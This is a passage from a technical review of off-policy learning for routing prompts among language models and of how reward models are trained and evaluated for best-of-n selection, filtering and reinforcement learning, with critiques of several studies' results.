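The Spotify data contain one outcome for each listener, so nobody could check whether a policy had picked the best system for a particular person. In a simulation, or a benchmark that stores the result of every option, researchers can hide most outcomes during training and then use all of them to evaluate the policy's choices. Tsiourvas and colleagues did this to study routing prompts among several language models. A router chooses a model before any has answered, so it reads the prompt but no candidate responses. It chooses from a short fixed list, like the treatments in a drug trial.

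### Two benchmarks with complete records

The first benchmark comes from *RouterBench* (2024). According to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), the benchmark contains 405,467 responses from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, to prompts from eight datasets, with a quality score and a dollar cost for each response. The second, SPROUT, comes from *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) and covers 13 newer models and about 45,000 prompts on science, mathematics, reasoning, document search and general requests. The language model Llama-3.1-70B graded the SPROUT responses against reference answers, so the recorded outcomes include any grading errors it made.

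Tsiourvas and colleagues scored each choice by its utility, which is accuracy minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the cost, and multiplied the result by 100. Only accuracy counts when the penalty is 0. At a penalty of 500, a response that costs a tenth of a cent loses 50 points, half the value of a correct answer.

To simulate the log of a working system, they kept one model's result for each training prompt and hid the rest. In each of ten trials they drew a new log and retrained every method. The routers read an embedding of the prompt from BERT, a small language model from 2018, or from Llama-3.2-1B. Most were networks with two layers of 200 units. The main methods were:

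- **Uncorrected baseline.** It predicts accuracy and cost separately and ignores how the log arose.
- **Regress-and-compare.** It predicts each model's utility from the prompts that model answered in the log.
- **Nearest neighbours.** It does the same by averaging results on the most similar logged prompts, a method adapted from CARROT, the router of Somerstep and colleagues.
- **Doubly robust regression.** It fills in every model's utility with a doubly robust estimate, then fits these estimates by squared error.
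- **Best-model classification.** It uses the same estimates but predicts only which model has the highest one.
- **Softmax-weighted regret.** It uses the same estimates again and minimises the smooth version of regret.
- **Full feedback.** It learns to predict the best model from the real outcomes of all of them.

The first four are plug-in methods and the other three are direct.

### The correction and the loss

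On SPROUT with BERT embeddings, the average utilities were:

| Method | Penalty 0 | Penalty 500 | Penalty 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | 66.88 | 54.08 | 38.97 |
| Regress-and-compare | 83.34 | 63.19 | 54.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.52 | 63.38 | 56.99 |
| Doubly robust regression | 83.54 | 63.58 | 54.56 |
| Best-model classification | 84.20 | 64.03 | 54.85 |
| Softmax-weighted regret | 84.97 | 65.51 | 56.95 |
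| Full feedback | 85.99 | 66.97 | 58.83 |

Doubly robust regression beat the uncorrected baseline by 16.66 points with no penalty, 9.50 at a penalty of 500 and 15.59 at 1000. Switching from squared error to softmax-weighted regret added another 1.43, 1.93 and 2.39 points. The second comparison better isolates the effect of direct training, because both methods used the same network and estimated outcomes. Its gain is smaller than the first, but it closes more than half of the remaining gap to full feedback at each of these penalties.

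Part of that gain arises because the network predicts utilities poorly. The nearest-neighbour method is also a plug-in method, yet it came within 0.45 points of softmax-weighted regret with no penalty and tied it at a penalty of 1000.

The results on RouterBench were less favourable to the direct approach. With BERT embeddings and a penalty of 1000, softmax-weighted regret scored 47.64, below doubly robust regression at 49.43 and regress-and-compare at 50.18. Best-model classification, the other direct loss, beat all three with 51.14. With Llama embeddings, the nearest-neighbour method beat every direct method trained on logs at nine of the 11 penalties. Tsiourvas and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently outperform the baselines, a stronger claim than these results support.

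They also report the area under each method's curve of accuracy against cost. On SPROUT with BERT embeddings, this area is 0.332 for softmax-weighted regret and 0.173 for full feedback, although full feedback had the higher utility at all 11 penalties. The area grows with the range of costs the curve covers, so it is a poor measure of how good the choices are.

### Logs that depended on the answer

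Doubly robust estimates rely on an assumption called ignorability. Among prompts with the same embedding, the model in the log must be unrelated to how well each model would have answered. Tsiourvas and colleagues state this assumption, but their simulated logs violate it unless the embedding determines which models will be right. They drew the logged model with probability

$$P(\text{model } t) = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}},$$

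where $a_t$ is model $t$'s accuracy on that very prompt. With accuracy of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers correctly is 2.7 times as likely to enter the log as one that does not.

When seven of the 12 other models answer a prompt correctly, the thirteenth model's answer has a 10.2% chance of entering the log if it is right and a 4.0% chance if it is wrong. A model that is right on 80% of such prompts will therefore be right on 91% of those where the log contains its answer, and one that is right on 90% will be right on 96%. The log shows a difference of about 5 points instead of the true 10. If the better model must be 7 points more accurate to justify its higher price, a router trained on the log will wrongly choose the cheaper model.

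The doubly robust formula doesn't remove this error. The outcome model learns the 91% figure from the logged answers, and its errors on those answers average zero, so the correction adds nothing. Weighting by the true sampling probabilities would have removed the error, but the probabilities estimated from the embedding cannot depend on whether the answer was right.

The comparison between squared error and softmax-weighted regret is less affected by this problem than the other comparisons, because both losses used the same distorted outcomes. The 16.66 points attributed to correcting bias are harder to interpret. In the example, the distortion keeps the models in their true order, and without a penalty only the order matters. Regress-and-compare reached 83.34 without using sampling probabilities, so the doubly robust step added 0.20 points.

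At a penalty of 0, the baseline and regress-and-compare both pick the model with the highest predicted accuracy. Tsiourvas and colleagues do not explain why the baseline's predictions were so much worse. The baseline was weak, with an average utility of 63.1 over penalties of 0, 100, 200 and 300. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.7 over the same range for choosing among SPROUT's models at random. There is little reason to expect that correcting for past choices will generally add 17 points.

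### One model for every prompt

On SPROUT, softmax-weighted regret reached a utility of 73.89 at a penalty of 200 and 70.47 at 300, with a reported variation of 0.00 over ten trials in both cases. Each trial used a new log and a newly trained network, so a router that matched models to prompts would be unlikely to reach the same utility every time.

The appendix doesn't list which models the routers chose, but this router almost certainly sent every prompt to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Raising the penalty by 100 lowered its utility by 3.42 points. If the router sent every prompt to the same model at both penalties, that model costs \$0.000342 per response, and adding back the penalty gives an accuracy of 80.73%. Sridhar and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini with an average cost of \$0.000341 and an accuracy of 80.8% on SPROUT.

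These figures also give the approximate utility of always choosing GPT-4o-mini at other penalties:

| Penalty | Always GPT-4o-mini | Best plug-in method | Softmax-weighted regret | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.73 | 84.52 | 84.97 | 85.99 |
| 100 | 77.31 | 76.65 | 77.53 | 79.34 |
| 200 | 73.89 | 72.42 | 73.89 | 75.55 |
| 300 | 70.47 | 68.95 | 70.47 | 72.16 |
| 400 | 67.05 | 65.81 | 67.38 | 69.47 |
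| 500 | 63.63 | 63.58 | 65.51 | 66.97 |

From 100 to 400, a rule that ignores the prompt beats every plug-in method trained on the logs, so most of the direct method's advantage in this range comes from avoiding harmful switches between models. That advantage is still real, because with about 2,700 logged prompts per model, each plug-in prediction is noisy, and the highest of 13 often belongs to a model whose prediction is too high. But a developer could get the same benefit by comparing the models' average utilities and keeping the best one, a baseline missing from the results tables. At 500, softmax-weighted regret beats always choosing GPT-4o-mini by 1.88 points, so its router must have used other models too.

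The softmax temperature may explain why the router settled on one model. Tsiourvas and colleagues set it to 100, which keeps the probabilities nearly even until the scores are far apart. While the probabilities are nearly even, training first favors the model with the best average utility over all prompts, and it may stop before the network learns which prompts are better suited to another model.

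Something similar probably happened on RouterBench with no penalty, where softmax-weighted regret reached 77.82 and varied by only 0.03. Somerstep and colleagues found that their routers could not significantly exceed GPT-4's accuracy on that benchmark, so always choosing GPT-4 would be hard to beat.

### Routing with nothing hidden

Somerstep and colleagues trained on the complete records, without simulating a log. Their plug-in router, CARROT, predicts each model's accuracy and cost, then picks the model with the best combination. It performed as well as a router trained directly to minimise the loss from its choices. Because no outcomes are missing, this comparison is closer to reward modelling with a rating for every candidate. The result is also consistent with the theory for flexible models with plenty of data.

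The plug-in approach also has a practical advantage here, because the same predictions can be used for every penalty, while a direct router is fitted to a particular one. To reduce the need for separate fitting, Tsiourvas and colleagues trained a network that interpolates between routers fitted at neighbouring penalties. On SPROUT with BERT embeddings, the network's utility at five penalties not used in its training was within 0.55 points of that of routers trained for those penalties.

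### Policy trees built on noisy scores

In the routing study, each log had one real outcome per prompt, and the doubly robust step estimated 12 others. A direct method can only be as good as the outcomes it receives. In *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, Hatamyar and Kreif (2023) tested how much this matters for the simpler decision of whether to treat a person.

They simulated 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people with ten characteristics, about a quarter of them treated. The outcome was a harmful event that happened to either 2–6% or 40–55% of people. They compared three rules:

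- A policy tree built on doubly robust scores, the method that Hatamyar and Kreif take from Athey and Wager. It sorts people into at most four groups by two levels of yes-or-no questions and searches for the grouping with the highest estimated value.
- The same tree built on estimated effects. The search is identical, but it uses a model's estimate of the effect on each kind of person.
- The plug-in rule, which treats everyone whose estimated effect is beneficial.

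Each rule's score is its advantage over its exact opposite, as a percentage of the advantage of an ideal rule. The ideal rule also used a factor hidden from the methods, so the methods could not always reach 100%. The table gives four cases from simulations in which treatment depended on people's characteristics.

| Case | Effect estimator | Sample | Tree on doubly robust scores | Tree on estimated effects | Plug-in rule |
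|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common event, effect unrelated to characteristics | Causal forest | 500 | 40% | 89% | 88% |
| Common event, complex effects | Causal forest | 5,000 | 54% | 58% | 81% |
| Rare event, complex effects | Normalised doubly robust learner | 1,000 | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Rare event, complex effects | Bayesian additive regression trees | 500 | 55% | 8% | 8% |

In the first case, the best rule ignores the characteristics, but the tree built on doubly robust scores split people into groups based on noise. The scores are especially noisy for rare events. If 3% of people have the event and 25% get the treatment, a treated person who has the event contributes about 0.97/0.25 = 3.9 to the score. The true effects are a few hundredths at most, so a handful of such people can determine where the tree splits.

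The normalised doubly robust learner in the third row reduces this noise by fitting a random forest to the doubly robust scores. Both trees in that row start from the same scores and use the same search for the best rule, so the increase from 62% to 69% comes from smoothing the scores first.

In the second row, the plug-in rule won because the trees were too simple. Even a tree of that size built on the true effects would have reached only 61%. The last row shows the risk of relying on the effect model. Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small trees, estimated the effects badly in that sample, and both rules that relied on the estimates failed. The doubly robust scores include each person's actual outcome, which partly corrected the mistake.

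Hatamyar and Kreif conclude that trees built on estimated effects outperform the others. This holds in most of their cases with a yes-or-no outcome, but less well with continuous outcomes. In the version meant to resemble rare events, with 500 people and the normalised learner, the tree built on doubly robust scores reached 48% and the tree built on estimated effects reached 32%. They also point out that the tree built on estimated effects lacks the regret guarantee that Athey and Wager proved for the original method.

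### When both working models are wrong

When the outcome model and the model of past choices are both wrong, a doubly robust estimate is usually biased by the average product of their errors. *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that this average can be zero even when both models have errors. For example, the products cancel if the weighted error in the treatment probabilities is +0.1 for half the patients and −0.1 for the rest, and the relevant outcome error is the same for everyone.

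To encourage such cancellation, they choose treatment probabilities that make the weighted treated and untreated groups match on selected functions of the patients' characteristics, such as squares and products. The usual method is to choose the probabilities that best predict who got the treatment. They then choose the outcome model's parameters to minimise the estimated variance of the rule's value.

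Their simulations made each working model either right or wrong, which gives four scenarios, with 500 simulated datasets for each. With both models wrong and 1,000 patients, the usual estimate of a fixed rule's value had a bias of 3.20, compared with −0.39 for the new one. The regret of the rules learned from these estimates differed much less:

| Working models | Patients | Usual doubly robust estimate | Covariate balancing |
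|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,000 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Both right | 4,000 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| Both wrong | 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.350 |
| Both wrong | 4,000 | 0.139 | 0.118 |

Cutting the bias by nearly 90% did not reduce regret with 1,000 patients, but reduced it by 15% with 4,000. The 15% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of each average is about 0.006. Bias that raises the estimated value of every rule equally does not change their order, much like the free constant in a reward model's scores. Only bias that differs between rules can lead the search to choose a worse one, and in small samples noise has a larger effect on that choice.

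This comparison shows how much a direct method can gain from good prediction, but not whether a plug-in rule would have done better, because all the methods in it are direct. Zhang and colleagues gave the outcome model two more variables that predicted the outcome but played no part in the decision. With 1,000 patients and both models right, this reduced the usual method's regret from 0.325 to 0.0035. With both models wrong, the same variables reduced the usual method's regret only to 0.310 and raised the covariate-balancing method's regret from 0.350 to 0.502.

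Covariate balancing would not fix the simulated routing logs either, because it can match prompts only on recorded features, and those logs depended on whether each model's answer was right.

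## Matched experiments on reward models

The same reward model can be ideal for selecting responses and poor for training a language model, so the first thing to settle is what its scores are for. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between its scores. In reinforcement learning, the same model can be a worse training signal than one that makes many ranking mistakes.

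### Selection needs the order, reinforcement learning also needs the gaps

The gradient of softmax-weighted regret explains the difference. Suppose a language model has one adjustable number per response and uses a softmax to turn these numbers into probabilities $p_i$. Reinforcement learning changes each number at a rate of $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $r_i$ is the response's score and $\bar r$ is the average score. If two responses each have a probability of one half and score 1 and −1, the better one's number rises at a rate of 0.5. If they score 0.01 and −0.01, the rate is 0.005, so learning is a hundred times slower, even though best-of-n returns the same response in both cases.

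Multiplying every score by 100 would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if the large gaps in a reward model's scores all involved texts that the language model almost never writes. Razin and colleagues therefore look at reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the language model is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold.

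They tested the result by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. Five reward models were trained on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss, and they ordered 59% to 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together, so it ordered every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five.

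The sixth model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the language model eventually exploits an inaccurate reward model's mistakes.

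The proof for best-of-n covers only perfect ranking, so it does not show which of two imperfect reward models will choose better.

### Three training targets for the same network

A developer might also use a reward model to filter training data, by pooling responses to many prompts and keeping those with the highest scores. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant free in each prompt's scores, and that constant then affects which responses are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much it matters to train that constant.

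Their experiment splits the squared error on a prompt's ratings into two parts. Let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its rating, and let bars denote averages over the $n$ responses to the prompt. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2 = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2}_{\text{errors within the prompt}} + \underbrace{(\bar r - \bar h)^2}_{\text{error in the mean}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\bar h$ the mean rating. If two responses have ratings of 3 and 1 and scores of 5 and 4, the errors are 2 and 3. The average squared error is 6.5, of which 0.25 comes from the gap between the responses and 6.25 from scoring both too high. Only the first part bears on the choice between them.

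The three versions of the training loss have the same first part. The second part uses the correct mean rating, the mean rating of a randomly chosen other prompt, or no mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. They repeated each version with five random seeds, using the same starting weights and data order across versions. They scored the responses to 1,123 held-out prompts and kept the top 30% of all responses pooled together.

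| Target for the mean score | Pair accuracy, 0.6B | Mean rating of kept set, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Mean rating of kept set, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean rating | 0.734 | 3.297 | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Another prompt's mean | 0.737 | 3.175 | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| No target | 0.742 | 3.202 | 0.761 | 3.226 |

Pair accuracy is the share of response pairs within a prompt that the model orders correctly. At both sizes, the model with no target for the mean had the highest pair accuracy but kept a worse set than the model with the correct target. At 1.7B, its kept set was rated 0.118 points lower on the scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it was lower with every seed. Random selection would give a rating of 2.850, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.808. The model with the correct target achieved 52% of this possible gain, and the model with no target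 achieved 39%.

The advantage of dropping the mean within prompts is much less certain. It is 8 more correct pairs per 1,000 at both sizes, but in another experiment, pair accuracy differed by about 20 per 1,000 between seeds of the same version.

None of the three losses measures regret, so this is a comparison among plug-in targets. Dropping the mean from the target is analogous to predicting treatment effects instead of outcomes. However, the mean is essential for choices made across prompts.

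### Changing only the scores' level

The three trained networks also differ somewhat in how they rank responses to the same prompt, so to isolate the effect of the constant, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski shifted the scores of six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining them. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference responses, then subtracted the average score of those references from every candidate's score. This doesn't change any best-of-n choice.

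On 378 HelpSteer prompts, the shift lowered the rating of the kept set by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. On IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, it lowered the share of kept responses that passed the strict check by 6 to 11 percentage points, again for all six. On a set of news summaries, the estimated effect was negative for five of the six.

Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and one of these had the largest loss. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, but in the trained networks this constant evidently contains useful information. A plausible reason is that the network scores each response from its text, so features that distinguish good answers from bad ones within a prompt also raise the scores of prompts where most answers are good.

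For filtering, deciding how many responses to keep from each prompt matters more than ordering them. If a developer left each model's ranking within prompts unchanged but could choose the best number of responses to keep from each, the mean rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add at most 0.06. These gains are calculated as if the observed ratings were the true ones, so part of the first gain is noise that no scorer could predict. Better filtering also may not produce a better language model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a model on the responses kept by raw or by shifted scores, they detected no difference between the results.

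### Squared error against Bradley–Terry on the same pairs

HelpSteer2, a later dataset, has both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses, so regression can be compared with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on 6,667 of these pairs. Regression fitted each response's rating by squared error, while the Bradley–Terry loss used only which response the annotators preferred. Each method got 24 trials to tune its training settings. The two versions of regression with a wrong or missing mean used the settings tuned for ordinary regression.

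They tested the models on the 378 original HelpSteer prompts, both by keeping the top 30% of all responses and by returning the best of four for each prompt. These are the results at 1.7B, averaged over five seeds:

| Training loss | Pair accuracy | Best-of-four rating, relative to Bradley–Terry | Mean rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, correct means | 0.681 | +0.016 | 3.222 |
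| Squared error, other pairs' means | 0.664 | −0.005 | 3.144 |
| Squared error, no mean | 0.650 | −0.027 | 3.162 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.668 | | 3.042 |

Ordinary regression's advantage over Bradley–Terry was 0.180 points across prompts (interval 0.124 to 0.244) and 0.016 points within prompts (interval −0.021 to 0.055). The experiment therefore gives a clear reason to train on ratings for filtering a dataset, but not for best-of-n.

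Regression also had more information to learn from, because a pair of ratings gives the level of each response and the size of the gap between them. Adding the rating gap to the Bradley–Terry loss as a required margin raised the kept set only from 3.042 to 3.072 and left pair accuracy at 0.668, so the gap alone doesn't explain most of regression's advantage across prompts.

At 0.6B, regression was also ahead when comparing responses to the same prompt, with a pair accuracy of 0.691 against 0.632 for Bradley–Terry. But in the search for training settings, the best Bradley–Terry run ordered 74.4% of held-out HelpSteer2 preferences correctly, and the best regression run 71.8%. The Bradley–Terry loss did better on preferences, the kind of label it had trained on, while regression did better when the test used ratings. HelpSteer2's preferences and ratings also differ somewhat. The preferred response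 had the higher helpfulness rating in 82% of the training pairs, the same rating in 16% and a lower one in 2%.

Dropping the mean made the choice within prompts worse here, whereas it seemed to help slightly in the experiment with four responses per prompt. The best-of-four rating was 0.043 points lower than with the correct means, and the interval excludes zero. One explanation is that ratings are scarce. Dropping the mean from a pair leaves only the difference between its two ratings, which is half the information, while four responses still have three independent differences. A network can also learn from the mean rating which features good responses have, even though the mean doesn't show which response in the pair is better. Least squares had the same benefit in the threshold example.

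A brief literature search found no experiment that trains the same reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a listwise or regret-based loss, then compares the two versions' best-of-n choices. HelpSteer's ratings would allow such an experiment, but it would need to be larger than the test above, where 378 prompts and five seeds gave an interval of almost ±0.04 points for the best-of-four comparison. Narrowing that to ±0.02 would take roughly 1,500 prompts if most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

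### From benchmark accuracy to the quality of the choice

Developers usually compare reward models by pair accuracy on a public benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of language models trained with the reward, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different results. Razin and colleagues' theory partly explains this, since training depends on the gaps between scores, which pair accuracy doesn't measure. Accuracy should be a better guide for best-of-n.

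*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured both on the same data. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as how formal or technical they are. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that calls for its style, for example by asking for a legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model succeeds at best-of-four if it gives the matching response the highest score.

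Among 24 models, the highest pair accuracy was 69.97% and the highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. If a model with 70% pair accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would rank the best response above all three others only 34% of the time (0.7³). The model with the highest pair accuracy had a best-of-four accuracy of 49.16%, so its mistakes must tend to occur on the same prompts.

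Zhou and Li conclude that high pair accuracy does not necessarily translate into effective best-of-n selection. This holds for absolute scores, but pair accuracy and best-of-four accuracy rank the 11 models in their main results in the same order, so a developer choosing among those models would have picked the same one using either measure. Their best-of-four measure counts all wrong choices equally, so it can't show how much worse a wrong choice is than the best response.

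Landesberg measured that loss for five language models used as judges, on 500 prompts with four responses each. The last column gives the share of the improvement from random to perfect picking that each judge achieved.

| Judge | Correlation with reference, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
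| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the order of their gains, even though it includes differences between prompts, while the correlation within prompts swaps the second and third. Five judges are too few to show which measure ranks judges better in general, but the result suggests that a flawed measure can still pick the right scorer when the scorers differ greatly in ability. It is less likely to do so when they are similar in ability, or when they are versions of one network that differ only in their training loss.

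Landesberg also calibrated the judges' grades with an increasing function that maps each grade to a better estimate of the reference score. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average. The share of the possible gain barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points, because an increasing function cannot reverse the order of two responses.

Asking the judge to compare responses directly helped more. When GPT-5 graded responses separately, it gave both responses the same grade in 60% of 7,000 pairs, and its choices achieved 21% of the possible gain. When Landesberg showed it both responses and asked which was better, ties fell to 4% and the share of the possible gain rose to 61%. Among pairs that had tied although their reference scores differed, the direct comparison almost always gave an answer and was right 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could tell apart many of the responses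 it had graded the same.

This improvement did not carry over reliably from pools of two to pools of four. In an exploratory best-of-four test with incomplete comparisons, pairwise judging raised the share from 21% to 51%. But in a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the tokens used, it did worse than grading each response separately for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

Developers who have only logged comparisons can still measure how well a reward model selects responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the chance that a best-of-n response beats one from a reference model, and notes that identifying this win rate doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose the first response in each logged pair is a random draw from the language model. Best-of-n makes a response that scores above a share $F$ of the model's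 output about $nF^{n-1}$ times as likely as in a single draw, so the developer can weight each comparison by that factor and average the labels. With $n = 4$, a response at the 90th percentile of scores counts 2.9 times and one at the median counts half. Two reward models can be compared directly this way because the labels are the same and only the weights differ. With $n = 64$, nearly all the weight falls on the top few percent of responses, and the estimate becomes noisy.

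### Policy accuracy for personalised reward models

Some reward models predict what a particular user would prefer, which is hard to do accurately. The strongest model on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether higher accuracy leads to better responses.

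Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each token the language model generates. At every step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of each token's reward to its log probability, and picks the token with the highest total. They define policy accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which this combined score, summed over the whole response, is higher for the response the user preferred. Policy accuracy therefore tests the score that the system maximises rather than the reward model alone.

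Reward model accuracy and policy accuracy were only weakly related. On summaries of Reddit posts, Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.08 and 0.31. This means that in a random pair of methods, the one with the more accurate reward model had the higher policy accuracy only about 54% to 66% of the time, ignoring ties. One method's reward model ordered 77% of pairs correctly, but its policy accuracy was 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the language model without any reward.

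Part of the reason may be that these reward models are trained on complete responses, while decoding requires scores for unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because a method designed to score individual tokens had similar problems.

Policy accuracy did not predict the quality of the output either. The system wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and each title was scored by how many words it shared with the researcher's own title. The correlation between this overlap score and policy accuracy was between −0.02 and −0.16, depending on the size of the language model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, two reward models with accuracies of 85% and 66% led to scores of 45.96 and 45.97. The score without a reward model was 45.46, so the reward probably had little influence on the text in either case. Giving the language model relevant examples of the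 user's past preferences raised the score to 48.90, more than any reward model did.

These results should not count as evidence against accuracy as a measure for best-of-n, because a best-of-n system scores finished responses, as in training, and does not add the language model's probabilities to the score. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-n because they consider it too slow for personalised text. But they defined policy accuracy because developers should evaluate the rule a system follows, using the kind of text it will score, and that reason also applies to best-of-n.

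### Learning from best-of-n winners

A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and build the choice of the best response into the training data. A common method is to draw $N$ responses to a prompt, have an annotator or another model pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response, which is either the worst of the $N$ or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

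Their cleanest case draws the rejected response independently of the pool. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry score of a response is the log of its probability of being the winner divided by its probability of being an ordinary draw, plus a constant for the prompt. If no single response is very likely, this is approximately

$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the language model's responses to the prompt that are no better than $y$. The score rises with true quality, so the reward model makes the right best-of-n choice.

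But the score depends only on a response's rank, not on how good it is. For $N = 16$, a response at the 90th percentile scores 8.8 higher than one at the median, and one at the 99th scores 1.4 higher than one at the 90th. These gaps are the same whether the best responses are marginally better than the rest or are the only safe ones. A model flexible enough to fit every prompt will still choose well, but a less flexible one cannot learn from these data which mistakes would be serious.

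In the two practical versions, the winner is always better than the response it is paired with. The loss therefore keeps falling as the score gaps grow, so a model with unbounded scores has no best fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the independent cases as $N$ increases.

A larger $N$ widens the gaps, which makes each ordering easier to learn, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. A best-of-n system most needs to tell the winner from the runner-up. With 16 responses, only one pair in 15 contains both if the loser is chosen at random, and none do if the loser is always the worst response.

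Pukdee and colleagues measured the trade-off using pair accuracy. On synthetic data with few training pairs, larger pools gave better reward models. From 8,192 pairs on, pools of two did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs they beat pools of eight by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger pools again did better when pairs were few, but with more pairs, smaller pools matched them without doing better. An existing reward model supplied all the labels in that test, so there was no disagreement among annotators.

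In the UltraFeedback test, 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from pools of two, although the larger pools required twice as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend large pools when labels are scarce, and say that a tournament can find the best of $N$ responses in about $\log_2 N$ comparisons. However, a knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, so the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the pools of two. Large pools save labelling effort only if annotators can pick the best of many responses almost as quickly as the better of two, as they perhaps can with images.

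Accuracy also depends on which responses go into the pool. The reward model learns a larger gap between two responses when a larger share of the language model's output falls between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses to the pools improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues explain that a safety test needs to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, and mediocre responses fall between the two.

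Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead choose which pairs to label as they go. Many earlier methods send annotators the pairs whose score gap is most uncertain, but Zhao and Jun prefer pairs whose order is uncertain. Suppose the gap lies between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. The first gap is estimated less precisely, but the order of that pair is already known, so the next label should go to the second pair. Zhao and Jun still fit the model by maximum likelihood and change only which labels they collect. In their experiments, this selection method improved both pair accuracy and best-of-n results over existing methods.

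They object, however, to judging a reward model only by its top choice. A model that correctly identifies the best of three responses may still misrank the other two, and they argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses. This error doesn't affect which response is selected from that pool, but it can affect the selection from another pool that contains the second and third responses without the first. A developer who cannot predict the pools therefore has reason to care about the whole order.

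Their goal of ordering every pair correctly also differs from minimising regret. Halving the difference in quality between two responses roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which is better, but halves the regret from choosing the worse one. A developer who wants low regret should therefore stop labelling the closest pairs well before their order is certain, and use the remaining labels on pairs where a mistake would add more regret.

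## Confounded, biased and missing labels

Every loss described so far treats the recorded label as the truth. Suppose two responses have true qualities of 6.0 and 5.5, but the second is longer, and annotators who favour long answers rate them 6.0 and 6.5. Under the direct approach, a scorer trained on regret learns to select the second response. Its regret is zero on the labels but 0.5 on the true qualities, and a held-out test with labels from the same annotators won't reveal the difference. The plug-in approach, which fits the ratings by squared error, reproduces the same mistake.

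### Users who write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions needed for preference labels to predict how people would judge other texts. Every combination of features must be able to appear in the data. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to the texts shown (consistency). The texts an annotator sees must also be unrelated to any unrecorded trait that affects the annotator's judgement (unconfoundedness). Developers often violate unconfoundedness by collecting comparisons from users who type their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like jargon more than other users do.

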